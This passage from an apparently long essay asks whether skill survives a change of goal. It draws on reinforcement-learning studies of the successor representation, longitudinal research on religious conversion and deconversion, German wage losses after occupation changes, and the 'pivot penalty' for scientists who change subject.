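The co-formation view predicts that converts will lose some skill even at familiar work, but the arguments for it imply different patterns of loss. If cached values are the cause, converts should do worst when they are tired or in a hurry. If they have the wrong state space, time to think may not help, because they will spend it comparing the wrong options. They should improve when somebody points out what they have overlooked, or after enough practice to notice it themselves. If Aristotle is right, their judgement about what to do should get worse while their arithmetic stays the same.

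The view also predicts that old values will persist along with old skills. Suppose two members of a church choir lose their faith, and one leaves while the other goes on singing every Sunday. The one who still sings should keep more of the old religious values, because the skill and the setting keep bringing them back. Simply comparing those who stay with those who leave would not show this, since people who still half believe are probably more likely to stay. It would be better to study singers who had to stop for an unrelated reason, such as the choir closing.

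Lingering values alone would not refute the swappable-goal view. Its defenders can say that the singer's goals never fully changed, and that a person with mixed goals will act on both. They would find it harder to explain a singer who had given up everything else for a new cause and still wanted to sing well to raise money for it, but no longer could.

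## The view that separability is a matter of degree

Wentworth's concession about stored judgements and Millidge's trade-off are both compatible with a view between the other two. On this view, a skill has several parts, and a new goal disturbs some of them but not others. How much of a skill a convert keeps then depends on the skill and on how the convert learned it.

Almost any result can seem to fit a view like this. It is only useful if its holders say in advance which parts they expect to survive.

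### The parts of a skill

A news photographer might join a church, come to care only about winning converts, and be asked to photograph its services. She would bring factual knowledge, such as how dark a room can get before a moving face blurs, and practised procedures, such as setting the focus while thinking about something else. Neither depends on what the pictures are for, so both should survive her change of goal.

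Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, give a musical example of how procedure can be separated from purpose. A pianist who takes up the guitar can play a familiar song on it, although the finger movements are quite different. The pianist can also use existing finger skills to play a new song.

The photographer's attention is harder to redirect. Years of news work have taught her to look for conflict and embarrassment, so at a service she may notice the man asleep in the third row before the faces around him. Aronowitz counts this kind of learned division of a scene as part of valuing. She can correct the habit, but it will probably take her more than one service.

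Her standards of good work may be harder still to change. She has learned to despise posed pictures, but a posed picture might serve the church better. Such standards often begin as a means to something else, like keeping a job, and there is some evidence from animals that a means can become an end. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that a cue came before sugar water, then gave them the sugar water with a chemical that made them ill. The rats kept pressing a lever that produced only the cue, because they had come to want the cue for itself. A photographer's contempt for posing could outlast her newspaper career in a similar way, though a professional standard is very different from a rat's desire for a cue.

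The last part is the motivation to keep practising, which a new goal affects most directly. If she decides that photography is vanity, she will stop, and her hands will slow over the years. If she thinks her pictures save souls, she may practise more than ever. Neither decision changes what she can do on the day she converts, so testing her after a month could give a different answer from testing her after ten years.

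These expectations can be tested. Soon after her conversion, she should handle a camera as well as before, but choose worse pictures for the church than an equally experienced photographer who had always worked for churches. If her camera handling also got worse, with the same equipment and effort, the co-formation view would explain her case better. If she chose pictures as well as the other photographer from the start, the swappable-goal view would explain it better.

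Franklin and Frank also tested whether people carry over "what to do" and "how to do it" separately or as a package. Their participants moved a circle around a six-by-six grid to reach a lettered square that paid money. They had to learn which square paid and which direction each key moved the circle, and the color of the display indicated which combination applied. In one experiment, each set of keys was always paired with the same winning square, and in others the link was weaker. The participants then saw new colors.

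What they carried over depended on their training. If keys and squares had always gone together, people tended to treat them as a package, and recognising the keys led them to expect the old square. If the pairing had been loose, they carried over each part independently. Ambiguous training produced a mixture of the two. If this is also true of skills that take years to learn, separability depends on a person's history. A photographer who had shot weddings, trials and advertisements should adapt to the church more easily than one who had worked for a single newspaper all her life. But the participants learned their keys in minutes, and professional training may not work the same way.

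### Three kinds of learner

Researchers have studied planning more precisely than any other part of skill. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) compares three agents that decide what an action is worth in different ways. One plans, one relies on cached values, and one stores where its actions lead but not how good those places are.

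This method is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced as a way for a learner to treat situations as similar when they have similar futures. The learner values an action like this:

value of action = Σ *M*(*a*, *s*) × *R*(*s*)

*M*(*a*, *s*) is the number of times the learner expects to visit place *s* after taking action *a*, with later visits counting for less. *R*(*s*) is the current value of that place. The formula looks like the planner's, but *M*(*a*, *s*) is a single stored number that counts visits over the whole journey, so the learner does not have to trace the route.

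Suppose a left-hand door opens onto a corridor to a library, and a right-hand door onto a corridor to a kitchen. The library is worth 10 under the old goal and 0 under the new one, while the kitchen is worth 4 under both.

The planner traces both routes, gets values of 0 and 4, and goes right at once. The cached learner has stored values of 10 for the left door and 4 for the right, with no record of why. With a learning rate of 0.5, it goes left, gets nothing and lowers the left door's value to 5. That is still more than 4, so it goes left again. The value falls to 2.5, and it goes right on the third try. The successor learner has stored one visit to the library for the left door and one to the kitchen for the right. It multiplies these by the new rewards, gets 0 and 4, and also goes right at once.

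Suppose the old goal returns and builders cross the corridors, so that the left door now leads to the kitchen and the right door to the library. Each learner discovers this from inside the corridors, without passing through the doors. The planner combines this with what it knows about the doors and goes right. The successor learner still has the library stored under the left door, so it goes left expecting 10 and gets 4. More visits may not help much, because the left door's value will sink towards 4 without falling below it. The right door's stored value is also 4, so the learner may never try that door, which now leads to 10.

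| Learner | New goal, same corridors | Old goal, crossed corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Switches at once | Switches at once |
| Cached values | Goes left twice more, then switches | Keeps going left |
| Successor representation | Switches at once | Keeps going left |

Russek and colleagues trace these two tests to Edward Tolman's maze experiments, in which he examined whether a rat could head straight for newly placed food and whether it could find a detour around a new barrier. They also suggest that the successor learner could correct its store by replaying remembered journeys while it rests, without walking every route again.

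The successor representation has another limitation that matters for conversion. *M* records where the learner's habits lead, and those habits served the old goal. Someone who has passed a chapel every day for years without going in has a stored number close to zero for the inside of the chapel. If that number is 0.01 and being inside becomes worth 100, the walk towards the chapel gains a value of only 1. A successor learner should therefore adapt better to a new goal the more often its old habits led to it.

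### What people do when rewards or layouts change

*The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Momennejad et al., 2017) tested people on both kinds of change. Participants learned two chains of three states, one ending in a large payment and the other in a small one. They then learned about a change while starting from the middle states, so they never saw its effect from the first states. In some cases the two payments had swapped places. In others the payments stayed where they were, but each middle state now led to the end of the other chain. Either change reversed which starting point was better, and the study measured how far people's preferences followed.

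In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, the 58 participants averaged 0.52 after a change of reward and 0.45 after a change of layout, on a scale from 0 (no revision) to 1 (complete revision). The gap was small but consistent. A pure planner would have scored equally well after both changes, and a pure successor learner would have scored 0 after the change of layout, so people seem to use a mixture. Even when only the rewards had changed, participants made about half of a complete revision.

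*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* also offers a rival explanation in which nobody stores a successor map. In this model, a person plans by recalling past episodes in sequence, some of which may be out of date. Memories of the old end state still carry traces of the old starting point, so the person is more likely to recall the wrong ending after a change of layout. The model scored 0.52 after reward changes, the same as the participants, but 0.34 after layout changes, well below their 0.45. If this explanation is right, a convert's mistakes would come from recalling outdated memories while planning soundly.

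People can also change the mixture. In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) had 100 people play a treasure game in which they chose one of two islands and then one of the two boats there. The boats' chances of giving a reward changed from time to time. Suppose the first island's boats now give a reward 67.5 and 32.5 percent of the time, and the second island's 85 and 15 percent, but a player has been choosing what is now the worse boat on each island nine times out of ten. A planner judges each island by its best boat and picks the second. A successor learner weights each boat by how often the player has been choosing it, gets 36 percent for the first island and 22 percent for the second, and picks the first.

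Kahn and Daw estimated how much each person relied on the successor method, on a scale where 0 means pure planning and 1 means no planning. The average was 0.60 after changes that left the better boat on each island the same, and 0.34 after changes that made old habits misleading. The estimate was lower after the second kind of change for 93 of the 100 players. People apparently notice when their habits no longer guide them well, and plan more. A convert might therefore go through a slow, deliberate period rather than a long run of failures.

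*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, partly confirms and partly revises the 2017 result. The preregistered online study recruited 520 people, half of them heavy drinkers. Each participant learned which of four routes through ten locations gave the largest reward, then started partway along and discovered a change, and finally chose again from the beginning without feedback. The odds of switching routes were about 25 times as high after a reward appeared in a familiar spot as after a change of layout. The 130 light drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash switched no more often after a change of layout than in a control condition that gave them no reason to switch.

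The participants did about as well when the new reward was on a route that people had hardly ever chosen as when it was somewhere familiar. This was surprising because the first case is the chapel problem, which a standard successor learner should fail.

Musial and colleagues think people most likely stored a map that gave every route equal weight, regardless of which routes they later preferred. The task had made everyone walk all four routes once at the start, which would have helped them form such a map. A planner that learns about rewards faster than about layouts could produce the same pattern. The data don't rule this out, but it seems less likely because people answered faster after layout changes (about 552 milliseconds) than after reward changes (599), and there is no obvious reason why a planner working through the steps would speed up.

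This supports the swappable-goal view, because a reward in a neglected place is more like a conversion than a bigger reward in a favourite place is. But the participants had already walked the neglected route, whereas a convert whose new goal lies somewhere they have never been has no map of it to reuse.

Cached values also had some influence on choices. In the best-fitting model, the map had a weight of 0.69 in the apartment and 0.63 in a virtual bar, with cached values making up the rest. This drop did not differ between heavy and light drinkers. Players in the bar collected drinks rather than cash, so the drop might come from the prize as well as the surroundings.

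People also reuse whole solutions. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, found that 38 participants given new tasks drew on the best solutions they had learned for earlier ones. People seem to score their old routines against the new rewards and use whichever does best. A convert who works this way would immediately be competent at anything an old routine suited, and would have to learn the rest.

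### Why a new reward is not a new goal

The participants in the treasure game wanted money both before and after the boats changed. Only the place to find it was different. Like Benito with his next task, they changed only their instrumental goals.

Rigoli also prefers the word "ends" to "goals" for things that people value for their own sake. Psychologists say that a volunteer told to read words and ignore their colors has the goal of reading the words, but the volunteer may not care about the words. They may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter.

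An experimenter also tells participants what the rewards are, or shows them. The successor learner in the two-door example switched at once only because it already had the right values for the new goal, and real learners may have to acquire them. In an experiment by Balleine (1992) that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Some then ate their fill. These full rats pressed the lever as often as the hungry ones when it no longer produced food, but soon stopped when it did. They had eaten this food only while hungry, and had to eat it on a full stomach to learn that it was now worth little. A convert might likewise sincerely believe that promotion no longer matters, and go on working for it until a promotion arrives and brings no satisfaction.

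These experiments also test little besides planning. Choosing between two islands doesn't require trained attention or professional standards, the parts of skill that a new goal should disturb most.

Laboratory experiments could also exaggerate the difficulty. Musial's participants made five test choices after each change, for virtual prizes, and had no chance to learn from the results. Someone who has changed their life for a new faith has far more reason to choose well, and years to find out which old habits no longer work.

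## Does religious conversion change ultimate goals?

Converts often say they now live for something else, but they could still want what they always wanted, such as respect or peace of mind, and have found a new way to get it. In that case, a convert who kept every skill would be no better evidence on whether skills can be separated from goals than Benito moving on to his next errand.

### The case that only the means change

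The psychologist Arie Kruglanski developed a version of this sceptical view to explain violent extremism. He thinks everyone has a basic need to matter, which he calls the quest for personal significance. Kruglanski (2013) compares it to what Rousseau called *amour propre*, a self-love that depends on the opinions of others. How people meet this need depends on what those around them admire. A surgeon might meet it by saving patients and a gang member by frightening his neighbours.

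Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues divide radicalization into three parts. The need for significance provides the goal, an ideology presents violence as a suitable means to it, and a social network leads the person to accept the ideology and act on it. Suppose a young man loses his job, his friends stop calling, and he joins a militant group whose members treat fighters as heroes. He may believe that his purpose in life has changed. On Kruglanski's account, he wanted to feel significant before he joined and still does. Kruglanski therefore hopes that the same motive can be directed towards something peaceful.

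The same doubt arises about weapons engineers who changed sides, such as the rocket designer Wernher von Braun.

There is some evidence that people turn to violence after losing significance. *Quest for significance and violent extremism* (2017) examined 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Offenders were more likely to have used violence if they had lost significance economically, or socially, such as through rejection. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review, describes experiments whose participants included imprisoned terrorists in Sri Lanka and the Philippines. Feeling insignificant made people more uncertain and made them want definite answers more. Obaidi and Kunst (2025) still treat the need for significance as a core driver of violent extremism.

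This evidence concerns why people take up a cause, but they may later come to value it for other reasons. The young man might join to be admired and after five years care about the cause for its own sake, as the rats in Parkinson's experiment came to want a cue that had at first only signaled sugar water. The study of offenders also compared violent offenders with non-violent ones, so it can't show how either group differs from people who never took up an ideology. And most religious converts never get involved with a militant group.

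The need for significance is also so broad that it can explain almost anything. A nun and a property tycoon both want to matter, so on this account they share an ultimate goal. To be testable, the sceptical view has to rule out some behaviour. If faith is only a means to significance, converts should give it up when it brings them contempt and they could easily win respect another way. A convert who kept praying in secret, with no fellow believers to admire it, would be hard to explain. A sceptic could reply that the convert wants to matter to God, but then it is difficult to imagine any behaviour that would count against the view.

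### Traits, goals and identity

Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that the effect of conversion depends on the level of personality. The most basic level consists of traits, which are stable tendencies in behaviour, such as the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience). The second level includes goals, attitudes, feelings and behaviour, and the third consists of a person's identity and the meaning they find in life. They thought that conversion, whether sudden or gradual, hardly affects the first level but can transform the other two.

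A shy, punctual lawyer might want to become a partner in her firm and see herself as the first success in her family. After a conversion, she might give up on partnership, work for a religious charity and see herself as a servant of God. She would probably still be shy and punctual. Traits describe how people pursue their goals, so finding that a convert's traits are unchanged does not show that her goals are unchanged.

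Change at the middle level doesn't show that a convert's ultimate goals have changed either, because that level includes instrumental goals as well as ultimate ones. "Go to Mass on Sundays" and "serve God" are both goals at this level, but someone could adopt the first just to please a parent-in-law.

The psychologist Robert Emmons has a method that could help separate ultimate goals from instrumental ones. He asks people to list their personal strivings, the things they are typically trying to do, such as "be a better listener" or "earn more than my brother". Emmons calls the most important, overarching goals in a person's life "ultimate concerns", and thinks religion can provide a foundation for them. An investigator could collect these lists before and after a conversion and ask what each striving is for. A convert who still wanted to earn a lot of money, but now wanted to give it to missionaries,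 would have kept an instrumental goal while changing the ultimate concern it served.

*Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents Attending Young Life* (Schnitker, Barrett and Emmons, 2014) surveyed 137 Western European teenagers before an evangelical summer camp, immediately after it and a year later. The first survey included a shortened version of Emmons's strivings questionnaire, but the teenagers found the full measure too taxing and the researchers dropped it from the later surveys, so the study could not use it to compare strivings before and after the camp.

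Declarations of faith may not reflect a lasting change in commitment. On the way home from camp, 42 of 134 teenagers said they had recommitted their lives to God, and another two said they had committed for the first time. Only 45 completed the surveys both before camp and a year later, including ten who had reported a recommitment. Among those 45, reporting a recommitment correlated at only 0.10 with the change in measured religious commitment over the year (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A sample this small could easily miss a modest link, but the result gives no reason to treat a promise made at camp as a new terminal goal.

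### Studies that began before the conversion

Few people convert in any given year, so researchers who want measurements from before the conversion have to follow many people and wait. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, did this with Chinese participants recruited through churches and universities in Hong Kong and Macau, and through Facebook. Of 455 people who were not Christians at the start, 46 called themselves Protestants three years later, 44 of whom had previously had no religion. The researchers compared these 46 with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never became Christians, matching the groups on age, gender, education and income.

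The results count against the idea that people convert to repair a loss. Before converting, the 46 converts had not experienced more major life events than the non-converts. Their overall distress was no different, although they scored higher on anxiety than the matched non-believers. Having religious friends did not predict conversion. The only clear predictor was the belief that only one religion is true, and people who held it had about 19 times the odds of converting. But the researchers did not measure significance directly, and with so few converts they could have missed a real difference.

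After three years, the converts' personality traits had changed no more than anyone else's, but their stress and anxiety had fallen more than the other groups' had. The changes most relevant to ultimate goals were in personal values, which the researchers defined as desirable goals that guide a person across many situations. Participants rated ten values on a nine-point scale. The converts came to care more about benevolence and tradition, while both comparison groups came to care less about benevolence. The converts' concern for achievement fell more than the other groups' did. Their concern for conformity also fell, although Christians usually rate it higher than non-believers do. Hui's team suggests that becoming a Christian in a largely secular society takes some willingness to defy convention.

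These shifts were modest. The difference in how the groups changed accounted for 3.5 to 5.7 percent of the variation that the rest of the analysis left unexplained for each of the four values. The result for tradition was the largest but also the least trustworthy, because answers to the tradition questions were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.35, where 1 is perfect). The benevolence scale was much more reliable, at 0.83. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the groups changed differently on five of the ten values, and at the usual threshold chance would produce an average of 0.5 false positives per ten values.

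The converts may have rated benevolence higher because their new friends admire it. The ratings show how much people say they care about something, but not whether they value it for its own sake or as a means to something else.

*Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used a larger and more representative sample, with 11 waves of data from about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 converted to Christianity and 450 left it. As people approached conversion, they prayed more and went to more services, but their belief in God did not increase. Some may have already believed before joining a church, and others may have joined for the company or to marry a member. In either case, joining would not mean adopting a new ultimate goal. Unlike the Chinese converts, the Dutch converts showed no change in well-being.

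*Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) examined personality in New Zealand over nine years. It measured the Big Five and honesty-humility, a trait that includes modesty and a lack of greed. Patheos, a website about religion, summarises the results.

| Study | Traits of people who converted | Traits of people who left |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues, Hong Kong and Macau | No more change than in comparison groups | Not part of this study |
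| Bleidorn and colleagues, Netherlands | Small falls in emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness | Falls in agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness |
| Stronge and colleagues, New Zealand | Rises in honesty-humility, conscientiousness and neuroticism | Before leaving, a rise in honesty-humility and a fall in agreeableness |

The three studies differ on which of a convert's traits change, except that both the Dutch and the New Zealand converts became somewhat less emotionally stable, which is the opposite of what many converts describe. Honesty-humility partly measures goals, because someone who has become less greedy wants different things. Its rise therefore fits with the Chinese converts' loss of interest in achievement.

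*Transactional effects between personality and religiosity* (Lenhausen, Schwaba and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why the trait changes are so small. The study followed more than 12,000 Dutch people through 11 annual surveys. People with different traits also differed in how religious they were, but a change in one person's traits seldom came before or after a change in that person's religiosity. The exceptions were that people who became more agreeable or extraverted later believed more strongly in God, and people whose belief grew stronger went on to become more agreeable. Most of the difference in personality between believers and non-believers therefore seems to come from stable differences between people.

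### What converts remember

Converts looking back on their lives report much larger changes. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998), in *Spiritual Conversion*, studied 130 Christian college students. Compared with students who were already religious, converts remembered feeling more stressed and inadequate beforehand, and a greater improvement in how competent they felt afterwards. Hui and colleagues describe two other such studies. Ullman (1982) found that 80 percent of converts to four religions recalled emotional turmoil before they converted. Halama and Lačná (2011) asked converts and people close to them what the converts used to be like. By these accounts, the converts had become more stable, outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, and had higher self-esteem.

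Schnitker and colleagues warn that converts may rebuild their memories to fit a "conversion script". Many churches invite new members to tell how they were lost and then found. A man who was fairly content before his conversion may remember that period as empty, because that fits the story and because he now judges his old life by new standards. Asking his wife doesn't remove the problem if she has heard him tell the story many times.

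Memories of the conversion itself can also become vague. When Schnitker's team surveyed the teenagers a year after camp, 22 percent were not sure whether they had recommitted their lives to God there, and 27 percent were not sure whether they had committed for the first time.

Paloutzian and his co-authors acknowledged that most of the research they reviewed was retrospective or compared different people at a single time. Their claim that conversion can transform goals may still be true, but they could not tell from this evidence whether converts' lives had changed or only the way converts described them. Measuring people before they convert reduces this bias but does not remove it. Converts who fill in a questionnaire afterwards may still compare themselves with an unfairly gloomy memory of who they were, and may exaggerate how kind they have become.

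On the other hand, the prospective studies probably understate how much conversion can change someone. They count anyone whose stated affiliation changed as a convert, so their averages combine people who gave away their savings with people who joined the choir for company. If a few converts had completely new goals and most had hardly changed, the average shift would be small.

### Leaving a religion

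People who leave a religion do not necessarily stop wanting what it offered. For *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion*, the psychologist of religion Heinz Streib and his team at Bielefeld University surveyed 129 people in Germany and the United States who had left a religious group, and interviewed 100 of them. They also surveyed 1,067 people who still belonged to those groups. About 66 percent of the American leavers and 59 percent of the German ones had joined no new organisation, but only about a quarter of all the American leavers and a third of all the German ones had done so and wanted to live without religion. Most of the others practised their religion in private, were looking for a new one or had already joined another group.

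The interviews suggested four typical paths. Some people grew up in a faith that they found restrictive and left it to think for themselves. Others converted when young to a demanding group and left feeling deceived, sometimes decades later. A third type left mainstream churches that seemed too vague, often for stricter ones. A fourth had tried one or more traditions in search of religious truth or spiritual depth and was still looking. The last two types fit the sceptical view well, because these people seem to have kept the same religious goal and changed groups to pursue it. Someone who grew up in a faith and left it for a secular life is a better candidate for a change of terminal goal.

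A person's goals may change long before they leave a religion. Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, used data from 4,451 people, 502 of whom had answered more than once. They compared people who left their childhood religion with people who stayed, using measurements from about eight years before and eight years after. The leavers were already less religious on every measure eight years before. The Dutch leavers' belief and practice also declined before, during and after their departure. Testing a leaver's skills a month before and a month after the formal break might therefore miss most of the change in goals.

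Some old values may also remain. *Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) surveyed 404 Belgian adults. Former believers cared about personal autonomy as much as lifelong non-believers did. They were somewhat more drawn to the transcendent than lifelong non-believers, but less than current believers. We would expect this if values partly survive a change of faith, as with Aronowitz's imaginary Masha. However, the survey took place only once, so the former believers may always have been unusually interested in the transcendent.

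Leaving a religion is also not simply conversion in reverse. The Psychologist reports another three-year study by Hui's group, of more than 600 Chinese people, in which those who left Protestantism showed no distinctive change in traits. Their distress rose in about half of cases and fell in about half.

### How much of a change conversion is

Most conversions in these studies look like partial changes of goal. The average convert prays more, cares somewhat more about other people and somewhat less about success, and otherwise stays much the same. That is less than the replacement of a terminal goal that Shah imagined, but probably more than a change of means. If the Chinese converts had only found a new way to pursue the same goals, they would have had no particular reason to rate benevolence higher and achievement lower over three years. They may, however, have been adopting the ratings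 their new friends would approve of, and no study has ruled that out.

The sceptical view therefore can't be ruled out for any individual convert, so it is best to choose cases carefully. A convert who gave up a career or a family for the faith, and kept to it for years after people stopped admiring them for it, has very likely replaced a goal that governed many others. Even if they still want to matter, nearly everything they do now serves something new. Someone who has only reported a different religion on a survey may not have changed their goals at all.

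None of these studies measured skills. The students who told Zinnbauer and Pargament they felt more competent were describing their confidence, and a rise in conscientiousness would show that people work more carefully, not that they have greater ability. Nobody tested how well the Dutch converts did their jobs, or whether a preacher who left the church could still keep an audience's attention. The decline in concern for achievement would also make it harder to tell lost skill from lower effort.

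## How much skill is lost in a change of career

A convert who also changes jobs will probably do worse at first for reasons unrelated to the conversion. To tell whether a new goal has damaged someone's skills, we need to know how much skill people lose when only their work changes. Most people who change career presumably still want the same things from life, such as a decent income and time with their family, so their losses can serve as a baseline.

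### What German workers lost

In the simplest version of Gathmann and Schönberg's model, which has only two kinds of task, workers keep more of their skill the more similar the new occupation is to the old one. Gathmann and Schönberg call skill that carries over in this way task-specific human capital ("human capital" is economists' term for productive skills). They distinguish it from general human capital, which is useful in any job, and from occupation-specific human capital, which workers lose completely when they leave the occupation.

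Real occupations involve more than two tasks. Gathmann and Schönberg used 19, ranging from cleaning to teaching, and calculated the distance between two occupations like this:

distance = 1 − Σ *q*ⱼ*r*ⱼ / √(Σ *q*ⱼ² × Σ *r*ⱼ²)

Here *q*ⱼ is the share of workers in the old occupation who perform task *j*, and *r*ⱼ is the share in the new one. Suppose the only two tasks are repairing machines and teaching, and that in one occupation 90 percent of workers repair and 10 percent teach. Its distance from an occupation where 70 percent repair and 30 percent teach is about 0.04, and its distance from one where 10 percent repair and 90 percent teach is 0.78.

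Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with social security records from 1975 to 2001 for men in West Germany who had started work in 1975 or later. A man's old wage predicted his new one better after a move between similar occupations than after a move between dissimilar ones. Among university graduates, the correlation was 0.37 for the nearest tenth of moves and about 0.15 for the farthest tenth. Distance should have made no difference if skills were equally useful in every occupation, or if workers lost all of them whenever they moved.

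The 2008 draft of the paper estimates how much of his wage a graduate would lose if he had to leave his occupation after ten years. The loss would be 12.3 percent if he moved to a similar occupation (at the 10th percentile of distance) and 30.1 percent if he had to move to a very different one (at the 90th). The draft's introduction describes the second loss as almost three times the first, but by these figures it is about two and a half times.

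The two losses follow from the draft's estimates that each year in an occupation adds about 1 percent to a graduate's wage through occupation-specific skill, and each year of relevant task experience adds another 2.3 percent. Over ten years, these gains come to roughly 10 percent and 23 percent. A graduate who moves to any new occupation loses the whole 10 percent. If he also loses a tenth of his task-specific skill, the total loss is 12.3 percent, and if he loses 87 percent of it, the total is 30.1 percent. Even the shortest move therefore causes a large wage loss, which the simple formula with two weights would not predict.

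These losses are calculated from average rates and were not observed in particular men. Gathmann and Schönberg estimated the rates from workers whose plants had closed, because those workers had not chosen to leave their jobs. But they still chose where to go next, and someone who takes a very different job may have found one that suits him unusually well. To allow for this, the draft also uses differences in how many similar jobs were available nearby. This raised the estimated value of task experience considerably among everyone who changed firms, but lowered it in the small group of graduates from closed plants, so the 30 percent could be too high or too low.

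The published version (2010) reports that task-specific human capital accounts for up to 52 percent of wage growth. In the draft, the estimate is 40 percent or more for graduates and less for other workers. The wage losses above come from the draft.

Wages are also an imperfect measure of skill. The estimates account for some occupations paying more than others. But a new employer may not yet know how good someone is, and long service can raise pay without making anyone more able, so the loss of skill could be smaller than the loss of pay.

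### Scientists who change subject

Scientists publish their results, so researchers can compare the same person's work before and after a change of subject. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how far 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 departed from their authors' earlier work. It compares the journals each paper cited with those the author had cited over the previous three years. The arithmetic is the same as for German occupations, with journals in place of tasks. A pivot of 0 means the author cited the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means the author cited none of the same journals. An author who used to cite two journals equally, and now cites one of them and a new one equally, has a pivot of 0.5.

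Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate these numbers. One had worked on coronaviruses in camels and viruses in bats, and had a pivot score of 0.18. Another had worked on HIV and influenza, and scored 0.51. The third had mostly modelled urban crime, and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the spread of the disease.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent were high-impact, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. This difference, which they call the pivot penalty, appeared in 93.5 percent of the 153 scientific fields with enough papers to test and in 91.3 percent of 127 patent classes.

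A small fall in the average quality of someone's work can greatly reduce how often it reaches the very top. If quality followed a bell curve, a fall of a little over half a standard deviation would be enough to cut the share of work at the top from 7.4 percent to 2.2 percent. This 70 percent drop therefore doesn't mean that scientists who make the largest pivots lose 70 percent of their skill.

Some of the penalty also comes from differences between people. If less successful scientists change subject more often, papers on a new subject will have less impact on average even if changing subject does no harm. Hill and colleagues tested this on 3.7 million records of papers and their authors from 2005 to 2010. Across all researchers, the chance of a high-impact paper was 7.5 percentage points lower at a pivot of 1 than at a pivot of 0. When they compared each researcher's papers only with that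 researcher's other papers, the difference was 4.1 points. Differences between researchers therefore seem to explain nearly half of the penalty in these data. The rest could still have causes other than the change of subject, since a researcher might change subject in a year when they have run out of good ideas.

### When events force the change

One way to deal with that problem is to study scientists who had to change direction for reasons outside their control. Hill and colleagues used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper because it is unreliable. They compared scientists who had cited a paper before its retraction with similar scientists who had not. After the retraction, the affected scientists' pivots grew by 0.025 more than the others', and their share of high-impact papers fell by 0.4 percentage points more. For those who had cited the retracted paper several times, the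 differences were 0.037 and 0.7 percentage points.

These scientists presumably still wanted the same things from life, so this is close to a pure case of changing task without changing goal. But the drop in impact is too large for the change of task to explain all of it. If the larger pivots caused the whole drop, a full pivot would lower the chance of a high-impact paper by 16 percentage points, four times the figure from comparing each researcher's own papers. Most scientists have less than a 16 percent chance of a high-impact paper to begin with. A retraction probably does other damage, such as taking away a result the scientist was relying on or making readers suspicious of related work.

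A smaller test has the same problem. In 2015, a project repeated 100 psychology studies and failed to reproduce 64 of them. Scientists who had built on the failed studies then made pivots that were slightly larger, by 0.014, and their share of high-impact papers fell by 1.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a full pivot would reduce the chance of a high-impact paper by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that a failed replication hurts scientists in other ways besides making them change subject.

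The pandemic drew scientists away from their usual subjects. Among 2020 papers on other topics, larger changes of subject went with lower expected impact in 89.5 percent of fields. Among COVID-19 papers, this was true in only 59.5 percent. Scientists who switched to COVID-19 were probably no more skilled in their new subject than earlier scientists who had changed subject. It seems more likely that demand for any work on COVID-19 made up for some of their inexperience. In most fields, the scientists who wrote COVID-19 papers had also already had more impact than their colleagues, so their success may hide some of the penalty for changing subject.

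### Lost skill or lost reputation

A scientist who enters a new field also leaves behind the people who know and trust their work. A physicist's first paper in biology might be as good as their last paper in physics and still get fewer citations because biologists don't know the author. If so, the pivot penalty would be mostly a loss of reputation.

Hill and colleagues partly tested this by comparing papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal. In that comparison, a full pivot lowered the chance of a high-impact paper by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 when the papers could be in different journals. About a quarter of the penalty for an individual researcher therefore seems to come from where the work appears. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (The Unjournal, 2025), a review of an earlier version, suggested that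 changes in what journals prefer might explain the penalty. The same-journal comparison partly answers this, because journals can't explain the remaining 3.1 points so easily, although readers of the same journal may still favour authors they know.

Young researchers don't seem to suffer less from a pivot, even though they have less reputation to lose. Among researchers who had each published five papers in the previous three years, the penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 percentage points for those in the first three years of their career and 3.1 points for those with at least ten years behind them. This difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the reputation explanation implies. A broader comparison did find a slightly larger penalty for older researchers.

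*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* gives limited support to another possibility, that editors and reviewers dislike work that crosses between fields. It found only modest associations between interdisciplinarity and the verdicts of journals and reviewers, some positive and some negative, depending on the kind of interdisciplinarity and the journal.

Students have even less reputation to lose than young researchers. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large American university. About 38.5 percent were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree. With grades, test scores and other differences taken into account, an average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent. The applicants had no professional standing yet,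 so losing it can't explain the drop. The drop reflects what a committee expected of them, which may have been unfair.

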